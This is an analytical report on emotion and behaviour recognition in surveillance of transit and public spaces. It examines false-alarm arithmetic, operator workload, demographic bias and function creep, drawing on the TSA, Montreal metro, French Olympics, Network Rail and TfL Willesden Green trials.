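TSA later shortened its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the remaining 36, which included the way a person swallows. TSA had cited 178 sources, and 137 of them were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 provided valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support.

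Screening might also deter attackers, a benefit that would not show up in arrests. A second review, also called *Aviation Security* (2017), found that TSA had no data on deterrence for any of its passenger security measures.

### Watching a metro platform

In *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016) studied real CCTV footage from the Montreal metro, where people make about 15 suicide attempts a year. Human viewers looked for both actions and apparent moods.

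The researchers mixed 63 five-minute clips recorded before an attempt with 56 control clips from the same cameras, recorded at the same time and on the same day of the week, when no attempt followed. After ten minutes of instruction, 33 students watched the clips once and ticked the behaviours they saw. At least one of two behaviours, leaving an object on the platform or pacing between the wall and the yellow line near the edge, appeared in 15 of the 63 pre-attempt clips (24%) and in none of the control clips.

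The students agreed about actions much more than about moods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.84 for leaving an object, 0.61 for pacing and 0.08 for "anxious or depressive" behaviour. The researchers discarded the ratings of four students who saw somebody anxious or depressed in almost every clip. People who looked glum appeared in five of the clips recorded before an attempt and in one control clip, a difference that could be due to chance.

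The absence of false positives in 56 clips is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare over a year of footage. If either of the two actions occurred in 1% of ordinary five-minute periods, the chance of seeing neither in 56 clips would still be 57%. Suppose software watched one camera in each of Montreal's 68 stations for 18 hours a day. At that rate, it would raise about 147 false alarms a day but only three or four true ones a year, because the two actions preceded only about a quarter of the attempts. That is about 15,000 false alarms for each true one.

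Checking each alarm on a screen for 15 seconds would take about 62 hours per true alarm, which might still be worthwhile. Slowing a train or sending someone to the platform 15,000 times per true alarm would be much harder to justify.

B also depends on how much time there is to help. About half of the people in the Montreal recordings made their attempt within ten minutes of entering the station. The review *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* notes that even automated systems leave very little time to intervene. Help may also have to last longer than one conversation. In one Montreal case, a person on the tracks came back up after an employee talked to them. The employee then left, presumably to get help, and the person went back down and died.

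### What operators do with the alarms

In the invented station, 5,009 alarms spread over a 20-hour day would be one every 14 seconds. A French trial shows the effects such a workload can have. Around the time of the 2024 Paris Olympics, the police and transport operators tested software that flags objects and actions, such as abandoned bags and people on the tracks, but not emotions. The results are in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, which French law set up to evaluate the trial.

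During the Cannes Film Festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators handled 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer on the ground, and left the other 31% unhandled. If operators in the invented station did the same, they would see about six of the nine true alarms, and the system's sensitivity would in practice fall from 90% to about 62%.

Alarms can also be correct without being useful. On the Paris metro during the Olympics, the transport operator RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts and 516 false ones. Three quarters of the alerts were correct, but staff passed only 14, fewer than one in a hundred, to the command post, partly because the stations were already full of security staff. Software that detects people in forbidden areas also flags maintenance workers who are allowed to be there, and the operator still has to check.

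Some operators in Cannes and at the Paris police became discouraged by the number of irrelevant alerts. Cannes later raised its alarm thresholds, and staff were happier with the results. Many also liked the tool from the start. One video operator at the national railway, SNCF, did not mind the false alarms because he always understood what had caused them. Errors in emotion recognition may be harder to understand, because an operator can see that the software has mistaken a puddle for a suitcase, but not necessarily why it has labelled a passenger angry.

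Operators may also trust an alarm too much. SNCF preferred that the software not mark the cause of an alert on the picture, so that it would not influence how staff analysed the scene. RATP would have liked such a mark, which makes checking faster. Deference to the first judgement was part of the SPOT procedure, because the points that led to a search also counted towards a police referral.

The harm an error does depends on the response. The gun detector in Cannes reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses. If officers had believed those alarms, they could have confronted innocent people they thought were armed. Only one alarm at the city's events sent police to the scene, and it was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

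### Flags that stay on file

A false alarm can still matter later if someone records it. TSA officers entered data on SPOT referrals into an information-sharing system that could pass it to federal, state and local police. If the invented station recorded every alarm, it would add about 1.8 million false entries a year.

Many of these false alarms would concern the same people. A commuter who passes the camera twice a day has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were random, she would have a better than even chance of at least one within seven working days, and could expect about 22 in a year of 220 working days. If the cause is the way she normally walks, the system might flag her nearly every day while rarely flagging other passengers. An officer who sees 22 alarms on file could mistake one repeated error for 22 separate pieces of evidence.

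### Misses and quiet screens

The Montreal viewers saw none of the listed behaviours in 30 of the 63 clips recorded before an attempt. Software that detected those behaviours perfectly would therefore have missed nearly half of those cases. Mishara and colleagues consider the only completely effective strategy to be platform barriers with doors that open only when a train is in the station. Barriers are expensive to add to old stations, but they don't depend on noticing who is at risk.

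Misses are also easy to overlook because they produce no alarm, so a manager could wrongly take a lack of alerts to mean that nothing happened. The Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators had rarely measured misses. RATP had set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that the software raised no such alert during the Olympics. After crowding problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of its cameras set up to detect crowding could have captured the problems.

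False reassurance does most harm when it leads to staff cuts. Suppose staff on patrol notice 30% of people in distress, and a manager halves the patrols after installing software that detects 24%, as the two Montreal actions would. If staff and software notice people independently, together they find about 35%. But if operators leave 31% of alarms unhandled, as in Cannes, the figure drops to 29%, slightly below the original 30%.

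### Can people, places and extra cues fix the numbers?

Supporters of these systems can reply that an alarm only directs a human's attention and doesn't stop anyone. That attention is scarce, as Blechko and colleagues argued when they proposed emotion alerts for CCTV operators. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. The French evidence gives this argument some support. RATP halved its response time after an alert, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue. The French Sénat noted that all the organisations using the software praised it, but it found the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the software.

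In the invented station, checking each alarm for 15 seconds would take about 21 hours a day, or roughly three people's shifts. The station could afford that, but the operators must also tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose the alarms are for people lying on the floor, and the operators judge 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones correctly. They would pass on about 8 true alarms and 500 false ones a day, which raises precision from 0.18% to 1.6%.

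People are much worse at judging hidden states. GAO examined reviews of more than 400 studies of detecting lies, in which observers were right about 54% of the time. Training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. If an operator judged emotions equally badly, she would pass on about 5 of the 9 true alarms and 2,300 of the 5,000 false ones. Precision would be 0.21%, almost the same as before, and she would dismiss nearly half of the people the system had correctly flagged. The comparison is rough, because detecting lies is different from recognizing emotions.

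Watching only selected places can also improve precision by raising the base rate. If the system watched only a spot where 10 of 1,000 daily passengers were in the state, it would produce 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, a precision of 15%. B would then have to be only about 5.5 times C. This works best in places where nobody should be, because anyone there is an intruder, whatever they feel. The French trial found the software most useful for detecting people in forbidden areas such as railway tracks, especially at night.

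Such a place is harder to find for emotions or intentions. The 60 Montreal attempts with usable footage happened in 35 different stations over four years, which is on average fewer than one per station every two years. Watching only the few stations with the most attempts would raise the base rate somewhat but miss most of the attempts.

Finally, a system can require several cues before it raises an alarm. If two cues are independent and each has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, 81% of people in the target state show both, compared with 0.25% of everyone else. Precision rises to about 3%. With three such cues it reaches about 37%, but the system misses more than a quarter of the people it is looking for.

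The gain depends on the cues being independent. If half of the people who wrongly trigger the first cue also trigger the second, precision with two cues is only about 0.3%. Mishara and colleagues suggest that two or more of the less specific behaviours together, such as standing on the yellow line for a long time and staring at the tracks, may indicate risk. But they also found such combinations in 7 of the 56 control clips.

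The cues that software reads from a walk are probably even more closely related, because hurrying produces several of them at once. Those cues appear in every frame, so watching a passenger for longer gives stronger evidence that she is hurrying but little evidence that she is angry.

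## Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups?

A commuter's normal walk may keep setting off false alarms. If many old or disabled people, or others from her culture, walk the same way, the false alarms fall more heavily on that group. A false positive rate averaged over the whole crowd hides this difference.

Unequal errors can have several causes. The training recordings may include few people from a particular group, or the observers who labelled the recordings may have judged people partly by appearance. The pose network may put the joints of people in that group in the wrong place. They may express feelings differently from the people in the recordings, and the operator may have put more cameras where they live or travel. Most of the direct evidence on unequal errors concerns faces or action detection, and very little concerns emotion recognition from the body.

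### Five per cent and ten per cent

Suppose that in the invented station with 100,000 passengers a day, 80,000 belong to group A, which has a false positive rate of 5%, and 20,000 belong to group B, which has a rate of 10%. Only 10 passengers are in the target state, so nearly every alarm is wrong. The system wrongly flags about 4,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B. If group B had group A's rate, it would have 1,000 fewer false alarms a day. Group B makes up a fifth of the passengers but receives a third of the false alarms. A twice-daily commuter from group B can expect 44 false alarms a year, compared with 22 for one from group A. The seller could truthfully report an overall false positive rate of 6%, which would not show the difference between the groups.

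A small difference in scores between two groups can double the false alarm rate for one of them. Suppose the anger scores of calm passengers follow a bell curve in each group, and the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of calm passengers in group A exceed it. If group B's curve has the same shape but sits a little over a third of a standard deviation higher, 10% of calm passengers in group B exceed the threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms in both groups but increases the ratio between them. If it flags 0.1% of group A, it flags about 0.3% of group B, which is three times the rate instead of twice.

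### Equal accuracy, unequal alarms

Even if a seller reports the same accuracy for both groups, one group may still face more false alarms. The table uses invented results from a test on two groups of 1,000 people, each including 200 who were angry.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 140 | 180 |
| Misses | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 |
| Correct silences | 760 | 720 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
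| **Sensitivity** | 70% | 90% |
| **False positive rate** | 5% | 10% |

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so group B's 40 extra false alarms cancel out its 40 fewer misses. The misses make no difference to a calm passenger from group B, but her chance of a wrongful alarm is twice as high.

Group B's extra hits offset its extra false alarms only because a fifth of the people tested are angry. On an ordinary day, when 20 in 1,000 are angry, the same system would be 94.5% accurate for group A and 90% for group B. Laboratory collections contain many examples of every emotion, so equal accuracy is most misleading in the tests that researchers usually run.

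### Recordings and labels

*How Do Asians Express Emotions Through Body Movement?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about new movement recordings by researchers in Japan and Taiwan, notes that earlier databases mainly covered Western populations and simple, repeated actions such as walking sadly. Software trained on those databases has had few examples of how people from other populations move when they are calm.

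The labels can also add bias, because the people who label a video see what its subjects look like as well as how they move. In *Deciphering the secret code*, Bente, Senokozlieva and colleagues (2008) argue that videos are therefore of little use for comparing nonverbal behaviour across cultures, since the performers' appearance is likely to activate viewers' stereotypes. The observers who labelled EWalk, the collection of campus walks, did not see the walkers' faces, but they could presumably still see build and clothing.

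Suppose viewers mistake 5 in every 100 calm walks by people in group A for angry ones, and 10 in every 100 by people in group B. Software trained on their labels learns to make the same mistakes. If researchers test it against labels from the same viewers, each copied mistake counts as a correct answer, so the measured false positive rate could be zero for both groups.

In their survey *Affective Body Expression Perception and Recognition*, Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze recommend testing a system against the judgments of observers whose labels were not used to build it. This would reveal the quirks of individual observers, but not a stereotype that both sets of observers share. Passengers' own reports of their feelings would be a better check.

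### The same posture in three countries

*Cross-cultural differences in recognizing affect from body posture* (Kleinsmith, De Silva and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2006) compared how Japanese, Sri Lankan and American observers judged still images of the same postures. The images showed a computer figure with no face and no sign of gender or culture, so the observers could judge only the posture.

According to the survey by Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze, Japanese, Sri Lankan and American observers all agreed most often with the actors' intended emotion when the posture was sad or depressed. But the Japanese observers consistently gave the more animated postures higher intensity ratings than the Sri Lankans or Americans did.

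Differences between groups of observers matter when a label depends on a cut-off, such as EWalk's average rating of 3.5. If American observers gave a lively walk an average of 3.3 and Japanese observers gave it 3.7, it would be labelled angry in one version of the dataset but not in the other.

In two studies by Matsumoto and Kudoh, which the survey describes, Japanese and American participants judged written descriptions of postures. Both groups used the same underlying dimensions, but in a different order of importance. Shibata, Michishita and Bianchi-Berthouze (2013) found that Japanese and British observers used different dimensions to judge the same sitting postures.

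People from different cultures may also move differently. *How Teachers Gestural Culture Influences Japanese Students* analysed classroom videos and found that Japanese and non-Japanese teachers' gestures differed in range, rhythm and symmetry. Emotion software relies on the size and timing of movements, so it could mistake a difference in teaching style for a difference in mood.

Software may still work across cultures despite these differences. Bianchi-Berthouze, Cairns and colleagues say in *On posture as a modality for expressing and recognizing emotions* that their earlier studies show systems can learn to recognise emotions accurately across cultural backgrounds. Noroozi and colleagues report that most studies find innate gestures and postures to be similar around the world, but consider the question unsettled. The agreement on sad postures in the 2006 study is consistent with such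 similarity.

The 2006 study's solution was to build a separate recognition model for each culture. That could suit a computer game whose players state where they come from, but a station would have to guess each passenger's culture, probably from appearance, and would apply the wrong model whenever it guessed wrong.

People's ability to recognise emotions in a group may depend more on their familiarity with that group than on their own origin. Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze describe a study by Tuminello and Davidson in which European American children recognised some emotions better in people of their own group. African American children who spent more time with European American children were instead better at recognising emotions in European Americans. Developers could therefore choose observers who know the people in the recordings well.

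### Women, men and older people

Lists of emotional signs can contain an unintended gender bias. Noroozi and colleagues include crossed arms and legs among the signs of fear, but they also note that women in short skirts often sit with crossed legs. A program that applied the list would find more fear among women partly because of their clothes.

The survey also repeats the common beliefs that women show their feelings more willingly and that men display more power and dominance, but adds that people increasingly regard these as stereotypes. An observer who believes them could label the same slow walk "sad" in a woman and "calm" in a man. The observer's gender might matter too. *An Effect of Gender in the Interpretation of Affective Cues in Avatars* (Kleinsmith, Bianchi-Berthouze and Berthouze, 2006) found that women tended to recognise emotion from posture faster, though this doesn't show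 that their labels were more accurate.

The main problem for older people is that ordinary ageing produces several of the supposed signs of sadness. An 80-year-old woman who normally walks at 0.95 metres per second, which is not unusual at her age, is 0.19 metres per second slower than the neutral average for the young adults Alvarez and colleagues tested. That gap is more than nine times the difference sadness made to the young adults' speed. She probably also takes short steps and may stoop, both of which are usually listed as signs of sadness.

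The emotion labels in most datasets don't account for age. An observer who sees an old man walking slowly with his head down may label him sad without knowing how he usually walks, and the software learns from that label.

### Wheelchairs and pose estimation

A system can also make errors before it assigns any emotion. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used pose estimation model on 2,464 images of wheelchair users from YouTube videos. In some images it placed a person's shins on their hand or on the wheels of the chair. It missed one wheelchair dancer entirely.

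The model scored 35 out of 100 for drawing a box around each person. It scored 71 when a rough overlap with the correct box was enough, but 29 when the match had to be close, so it often located the person but drew the box imprecisely. It scored 63 for locating joints.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model further on computer-generated pictures of wheelchair users. On the same test images, its score for boxes rose to 69 and its score for joints to 68. The model had therefore done badly largely because its training lacked suitable examples, rather than because the images were too difficult. Huang and colleagues cite a review of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none showing disabled people doing sports, artistic activities or everyday tasks.

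The standard model did especially badly on people who took up a small part of the picture. It scored only 3 for drawing boxes around people who appeared medium-sized in the picture (about 1,000 to 9,200 pixels in area in this benchmark), and the extra training raised the score to 60. A seated passenger 1.3 metres high and 0.7 metres wide would cover about 8,400 pixels in the concourse camera's picture.

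Skeletons are also based on a standard body. Huang and colleagues' method gives everyone four limbs, and they acknowledge that people with amputations need a different approach. Two wheelchair users with artificial legs told them that the skeleton should reflect their actual bodies. If software estimates a position for a wrist that a passenger does not have, it may use that position to calculate her arm swing.

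The errors also affect behaviour detection, where a miss can be worse than a false alarm. For *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) filmed 46 people, some in wheelchairs, performing everyday actions and falls. The best systems reached an average F1 score of 87% without wheelchairs and 79% with them, although the two tests used different lists of actions.

Both lists include falls, which allows a closer comparison. The skeleton-based system that performed best overall on the non-wheelchair recordings scored 93% on falls in those recordings and 87% on falls involving wheelchairs. A system using general-purpose image features scored 85% on falls without wheelchairs and 41% on falls with them. The wheelchair users were actors because Lamsal and colleagues considered staged falls unsafe for regular users, so the results may differ for people who use a wheelchair every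 day.

### When the skeleton is right but the reading is wrong

Even accurate pose estimation can lead to the wrong emotion label when a person moves in an unusual way. Many people with Parkinson's disease take short, slow steps, stoop and swing their arms very little. The table compiled by Lu and colleagues lists these as typical signs of sadness, so the better the software measures this walk, the more confidently it may label a cheerful person as sad. The disease can also reduce facial movement, so adding a face classifier might not correct the mistake.

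Many autistic people rock, flap their hands or pace, sometimes because they are anxious and sometimes because they are happy or concentrating. A system that looks for pacing could alert staff to an autistic passenger who is just waiting for a train. A welfare check may be harmless, but a police officer who interprets the alert as a threat could frighten someone who already finds the station overwhelming.

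Lu and colleagues discuss research that uses skeleton data to detect depression and autism. If software can tell autistic people from others by how they move, emotion software trained on non-autistic people is likely to misread some autistic people. This is an inference, and it doesn't show how often this happens or whether autistic people get more false alarms overall.

### Race

The clearest measurements of racial bias come from studies of faces. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much each player smiled. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions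 were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as players smiled more widely.

Those products are now eight years old, but later research has also found differences by race. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) measured bias in several models that recognise facial expressions and found that, on average, bias was greatest by race and least by age. One of its measures, equal opportunity, compares groups by how often a system recognises an emotion when it is present. The example of groups A and B shows that a system could do well on that measure while raising twice as many false alarms for one group as for the other.

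*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) and *Biased Heritage* (2025) also cover faces. There seems to be no comparable audit from 2025 or 2026 of a system that recognises emotion from the body. The wheelchair comparison by Lamsal and colleagues is useful, but it concerns actions rather than emotions and covers only one kind of disability.

Body-based systems may reduce some racial bias compared with systems that analyse faces, because a skeleton contains no information about skin colour. But bias could still enter through the pose network, which works from the original picture, or through the labels, since the observers who supplied them may have seen the original video. The skeleton also preserves cultural differences in movement, which is how software could often tell Japanese and Taiwanese performers apart in DIEM-A.

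Researchers can't check for such bias without knowing which groups the people in the recordings belong to. *See the Emotion* (2026), a paper on recognising emotion from faces and brain signals, reports that its datasets have no labels for race or culture and consist mainly of people aged 18 to 35. Converting recordings to anonymous skeletons to protect people's identities can also remove the information needed to compare groups.

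### Where the cameras are

Software with the same error rate for everyone can still burden one group more than another. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% for all passengers, but a city installs the system mainly in one district. A resident who passes four cameras on each of 220 working days can expect 44 false alarms a year, while someone from a district without cameras can expect none. The resident's total matches that of the group B commuter, who passes a camera twice a day with a 10% false positive rate.

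An operator may have a good reason for the choice, such as a record of assaults at a particular station. But if police record more assaults where they patrol more, the record partly reflects earlier choices about whom to watch. Reported trials of emotion recognition on Uyghurs in Xinjiang are a starker example, because the choice of whom to scan singled out a group regardless of how accurate the software was.

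### Better data and separate tests

The wheelchair results show that broader training data can greatly improve pose estimation. The same method is harder to apply to emotion. Adding recordings of older people helps only if the labels are right. If observers labeled people as sad because they looked sad, the software would learn the mistake that the recordings should correct. The recordings would need to include the older people's own accounts of how they felt.

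Developers should also publish false positive rates for each group, which requires testing enough people from each. If a system wrongly flags 5 of 100 calm wheelchair users, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If it wrongly flags 50 of 1,000, the range is about 4% to 7%, which rules out a rate of 10%. If one passenger in 500 uses a wheelchair, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would need at least five days to see 1,000 of them.

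When the target state is extremely rare, almost every alarm is false, so the share of a group that the system flags is close to that group's false positive rate. Testers can therefore avoid most of the interviews, but they still need to know who belongs to which group. They can see most wheelchairs, but they can't see autism, and guessing someone's race from a video introduces further errors.

If the rates are unequal, an operator could use a higher threshold for group B, but the software would then miss more cases in that group. It would also have to classify each passenger by group, including sensitive groups such as disabled people.

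### Comparing people with themselves

A more promising remedy is to compare each person's movement with their own usual movement, known as a personal baseline. In the earlier example, the program trained on Anna and Ben misjudged Cara, although all three walked 0.1 metres per second faster when angry. If the program subtracts each person's average speed, every calm walk becomes −0.05 and every angry walk +0.05, so it can classify Cara correctly.

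In *Emotion inference from human body motion*, Bernhardt (2010) tested emotion-recognition software on motion-capture recordings of 30 people acting four emotional states. Guessing would score 25%. From walking, the software recognised 56% of the emotions without a personal baseline and 77% with one. For knocking on a door, the baseline raised the score from 48% to 81%.

Comparing people with their own baseline could help the groups that suffer most from a fixed standard. An older woman's slow walk would no longer count as a sign of sadness, because she always walks that way. The baseline would work less well for someone whose movement changes during the day for reasons other than emotion, as often happens in Parkinson's disease when medication wears off.

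A baseline is hard to get for a stranger. Bernhardt's recordings contained equal numbers of each emotion for each person, so the average was not biased towards any emotion. A station camera records whatever mood a passenger is in. If she is distressed every morning for a month, her distress becomes her baseline and the software stops detecting it. If she passes only once, the software has no earlier recordings to average.

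Bernhardt tested whether a simple calibration movement, lowering the arms from a starting position, could predict a person's habits in other actions. It raised the score for knocking from 48% to 62% but did not help for walking, where the score was 55% with calibration and 56% without. Passengers also can't be expected to perform a calibration movement on their way to the train. He found that age and gender were weak predictors of how people move their upper bodies, so adjusting for a passenger's apparent age and gender would remove little of the difference between individuals.

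Software could also compare the end of a passenger's visit with the beginning. That might show that someone waiting on a platform has become agitated, but a woman who crosses the concourse in 16 seconds leaves very little to compare, and if she arrives angry, the software will use her anger as the baseline.

Over several weeks, a station could build up a baseline of how each regular passenger moves. It would have to recognise the person on every visit, by face, gait or travel card, so a system meant only to label emotions would also have to identify people. Commuters would be identified but get more accurate results, while tourists and other one-time visitors would still be judged by how other people move.

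## Where have these systems been used on the public, and how have their purposes spread?

Few known deployments infer emotion from whole-body movement, as the software in the research papers does. The systems used in stations and streets mostly analyze faces or flag actions, such as sitting on a bench for too long. Some also acquired uses that had little to do with their original purpose.

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It may be lawful, open and useful. The objection is that people's reasons for accepting the first purpose may not apply to the second. Showing that function creep has happened requires evidence that somebody used the system for the new purpose. An aggression detector that is built into a camera but has never been switched on is evidence only that function creep would be easy.

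### Network Rail's cameras at the ticket barriers

Network Rail, the publicly owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at large stations in 2022. The *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023), by the supplier Cisco, describes the trial at Waterloo, Euston, Leeds, Glasgow Central, Manchester Piccadilly and Reading. Each station had five to seven cameras that could detect people and vehicles, plus sensors for conditions such as air quality. Railnews (2024) lists three smaller stations that apparently had similar trials.

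Most of the functions concerned safety and needed only people's positions. For example, staff received an alert if a person appeared on the tracks. Between 1 February and 16 March 2023, the system raised 204 trespass alerts at four stations, and 136 of them were false. (Cisco's printed total is 65, which leaves out Leeds.) Passengers boarding trains or reflected in their windows caused many of the early errors. After the developers taught the system to recognise trains, only 3 of the next 165 alerts were false. All 165 came from Glasgow, and the 162 correct ones were for engineers working on the track, so they don't show how well the system would detect a real trespasser.

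A separate function, called "Demographics", analysed faces using one camera at each station, generally the one facing the ticket barriers. When people crossed a virtual line, the system sent a still image to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, which could estimate their gender, age range and emotion (such as happy, sad or angry). Cisco gives two conflicting rates for this, one image every second while people were crossing and at most one every five seconds. Even at the slower rate, six cameras running for 18 hours could send about 78,000 images a day.

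Cisco suggested the emotion data could "potentially" measure customer satisfaction. It also thought the demographic data could raise advertising and retail revenue, an idea advertisers on the São Paulo metro had already tried. But Cisco never managed to engage Network Rail's property team, which it considered essential to deciding how the data should be used.

Nobody knew how accurate the results were, and Cisco couldn't check them because it couldn't tell which images had gone to Amazon. It repeated Amazon's claim of over 80% accuracy but warned that this depended on a very clear view of the face. It also advised treating the emotion results with more caution than the other results.

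Station managers disagreed about the function. Management at Manchester Piccadilly and Glasgow Central thought it could help customer service, and Glasgow management also wanted to know, for safety reasons, when a high proportion of travellers were women. Management at Reading saw no value in it and suggested dropping it unless the property team found a use for it.

### Did the cameras read emotions?

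Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request, and the press reported on them in June 2024. In the group's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024), head of research Jake Hurfurt accuses Network Rail of using "discredited emotion recognition technology against unwitting commuters". He also complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

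A Network Rail spokesperson told the PA news agency that no analysis of emotions took place (Lancefield, 2024, *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*). The company accepted that the system had sent images to Rekognition to record details such as gender and age range, but said that this part of the programme had ended. It also said that it always complies with surveillance law and works with the police and security services to keep its use of technology proportionate.

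Purple Transform, which made the dashboard for the trial, told WIRED that the emotion function was discontinued during the tests, according to Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech*. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no analysis took place, because the function would have to be running before it could be discontinued.

The documents don't settle whether any emotion analysis took place. Cisco wrote that Rekognition "provides information on gender, age range and emotion", which suggests that emotion scores existed at some point. Yet the feedback forms from Manchester, Reading and Glasgow describe the function only as a count of passengers by gender and age. Network Rail may mean that nobody looked at the emotion scores or used them, which would fit the documents but is a narrower claim than saying that no analysis took place. Either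 way, many passengers' face images went to an outside company's servers, and nobody has produced evidence that an emotion score affected how staff treated anyone.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not appear to have published a decision on Hurfurt's complaint. In response to a separate freedom of information request, which did not cover Network Rail, the ICO (2024) said it had found no complaints mentioning Rekognition against three Amazon companies. The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing* cites a Times report that the wider trial continued after the emotion and demographic part ended.

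### From falls to fare evaders at Willesden Green

The trial at Willesden Green Underground station grew out of Network Rail's. In February 2021, the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 presented a system it had delivered for Network Rail to a Transport for London (TfL) group responsible for reducing customer injuries. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes the resulting trial, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL considered 77 possible uses and chose 11 groups of them, including falls, people on the track, litter, crime and fare evasion. The software measured actions, positions and objects, and did not identify emotions.

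Some triggers came close to inferring a state of mind. Staff received an alert when someone sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes or stayed over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL had based some of its time limits on behaviour before past suicide attempts. These and similar triggers produced over 4,500 alerts, of which staff acknowledged 36%. The bench rule accounted for 1,953 of the alerts, and someone waiting for a friend would set it off just as someone in distress would.

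Raised arms, which the software used as a substitute for aggression, produced 66 alerts, including those from rehearsals in which staff acted out each behaviour. Nobody reported any workplace violence at the station during the trial, so none of the alerts matched a reported attack on staff.

TfL found a second use for the same trigger. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. This use has a much sounder basis than the first because staff raise their arms deliberately as a signal, so the software can simply detect the gesture without having to infer its meaning.

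TfL had included the trigger for people on the floor to find anyone who was injured or unwell, and it did detect several customers who had fallen. It also raised alerts for rough sleepers and beggars at both entrances, which TfL counted as a benefit because staff could monitor them remotely and offer help. Some rough sleepers may welcome a visit from staff, while others may expect to be moved on, but the same alert that finds fallen passengers also puts homeless people under observation.

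Fare evasion changed the project most. It accounted for over 26,000 of the more than 44,000 alerts, or about 59%, though TfL had first discussed the system as a way to reduce injuries. At first, TfL used the fare evasion data only for statistics. It had agreed with the trade unions that the software wouldn't alert station staff to fare evaders, as confronting them could lead to violence. The system blurred all faces and kept images for 14 days.

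Towards the end of the first six months, TfL extended the trial and changed these rules for fare evaders. It approved removing the blur from their faces and drew up requirements to:

- keep images of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days
- link separate incidents that involved the same person
- search and export the records

TfL had ruled out facial recognition, so staff and inspectors were to match people by eye. Station staff would report someone they recognised, and an inspector would find the matching alert and link it to earlier ones to work out when that person usually travelled. Inspectors could then wait for that person at the gates at those times.

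Staff submitted too few reports to build a case against anyone, and the trial ran out of time. The change was still function creep, because TfL turned a system that produced anonymous statistics into one designed to find and prosecute individuals. It did so openly within the organisation, where privacy staff worked on a revised impact assessment and two steering groups backed the extension. Passengers who had walked through the station under the earlier rules had no part in the decision.

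TfL presents the results as a success, partly because supervisors marked only 1% of alerts as invalid. That figure looks low, because 1% of the 19,000 alerts sent to supervisors would be 190, and the trigger for unfolded bicycles and e-scooters alone produced 644. TfL switched that trigger off because the software couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter and produced many false alerts. Supervisors may have marked many of these as valid but needing no action. Staff also acknowledged only a little over 60% of the alerts, so they may never have assessed some of the false ones.

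TfL said that the technology would not make decisions for staff or replace them. In Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters' behaviour in a new trail* (2024), senior advocacy officer Madeleine Stone calls such monitoring "a slippery slope towards a surveillance state" and asks for public consultation. The best evidence for her argument at this station is that faces were unblurred within a year, although only those of people the software had flagged for evading fares.

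### Distress in Lucknow, danger in Sochi and suspects in China

Other police and security services have set out to detect feelings or intentions directly. In January 2021, police in the Indian city of Lucknow announced a plan to curb harassment with five cameras that would analyse the faces of women in the street for signs of distress and alert nearby officers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022) reports that the plan was widely condemned, mainly because it put the victims of harassment under surveillance instead of the perpetrators.

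The plan also relied on a weak inference from a woman's expression to whether she was being harassed. A woman may look distressed because of a phone call, and a woman being harassed may keep a neutral face or smile to get away. An officer could ask her whether she needed help, which is a relatively mild response to a false alarm, but she would also learn from each visit that the police were watching her face. The announcement is evidence of what the police intended, but not that they installed the cameras or that the cameras ever helped anyone.

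VibraImage, software that analyses head movements, scanned train passengers before the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics to look for potential terrorists. On the concourse camera from earlier sections, a head movement of one millimetre would shift the head in the picture by about a tenth of a pixel. Software like this therefore needs a camera that frames the head much more closely, as one at a security checkpoint can. A closer view makes the movement easier to measure, but it doesn't show that the movement reveals a dangerous state of mind.

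The evidence about China consists of brief reports and sales claims. The Tony Blair Institute mentions that systems for inferring risk or suspicion are already in use in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, but doesn't describe the cameras or what happened to the people they scanned. Outsiders have little chance of checking how often the police there rely on emotion labels.

*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports from a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, where firms claimed that their products could help officers assess suspects' mental state and risk level. Tiandy, a surveillance camera maker, showed a camera that estimates heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen in up to six people who stand in front of it for about ten seconds. A screen marks abnormal values in yellow or red. The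 company said the results were more than 90% accurate and recommended the camera for the waiting areas of interrogation rooms, where four cameras could cover two dozen people.

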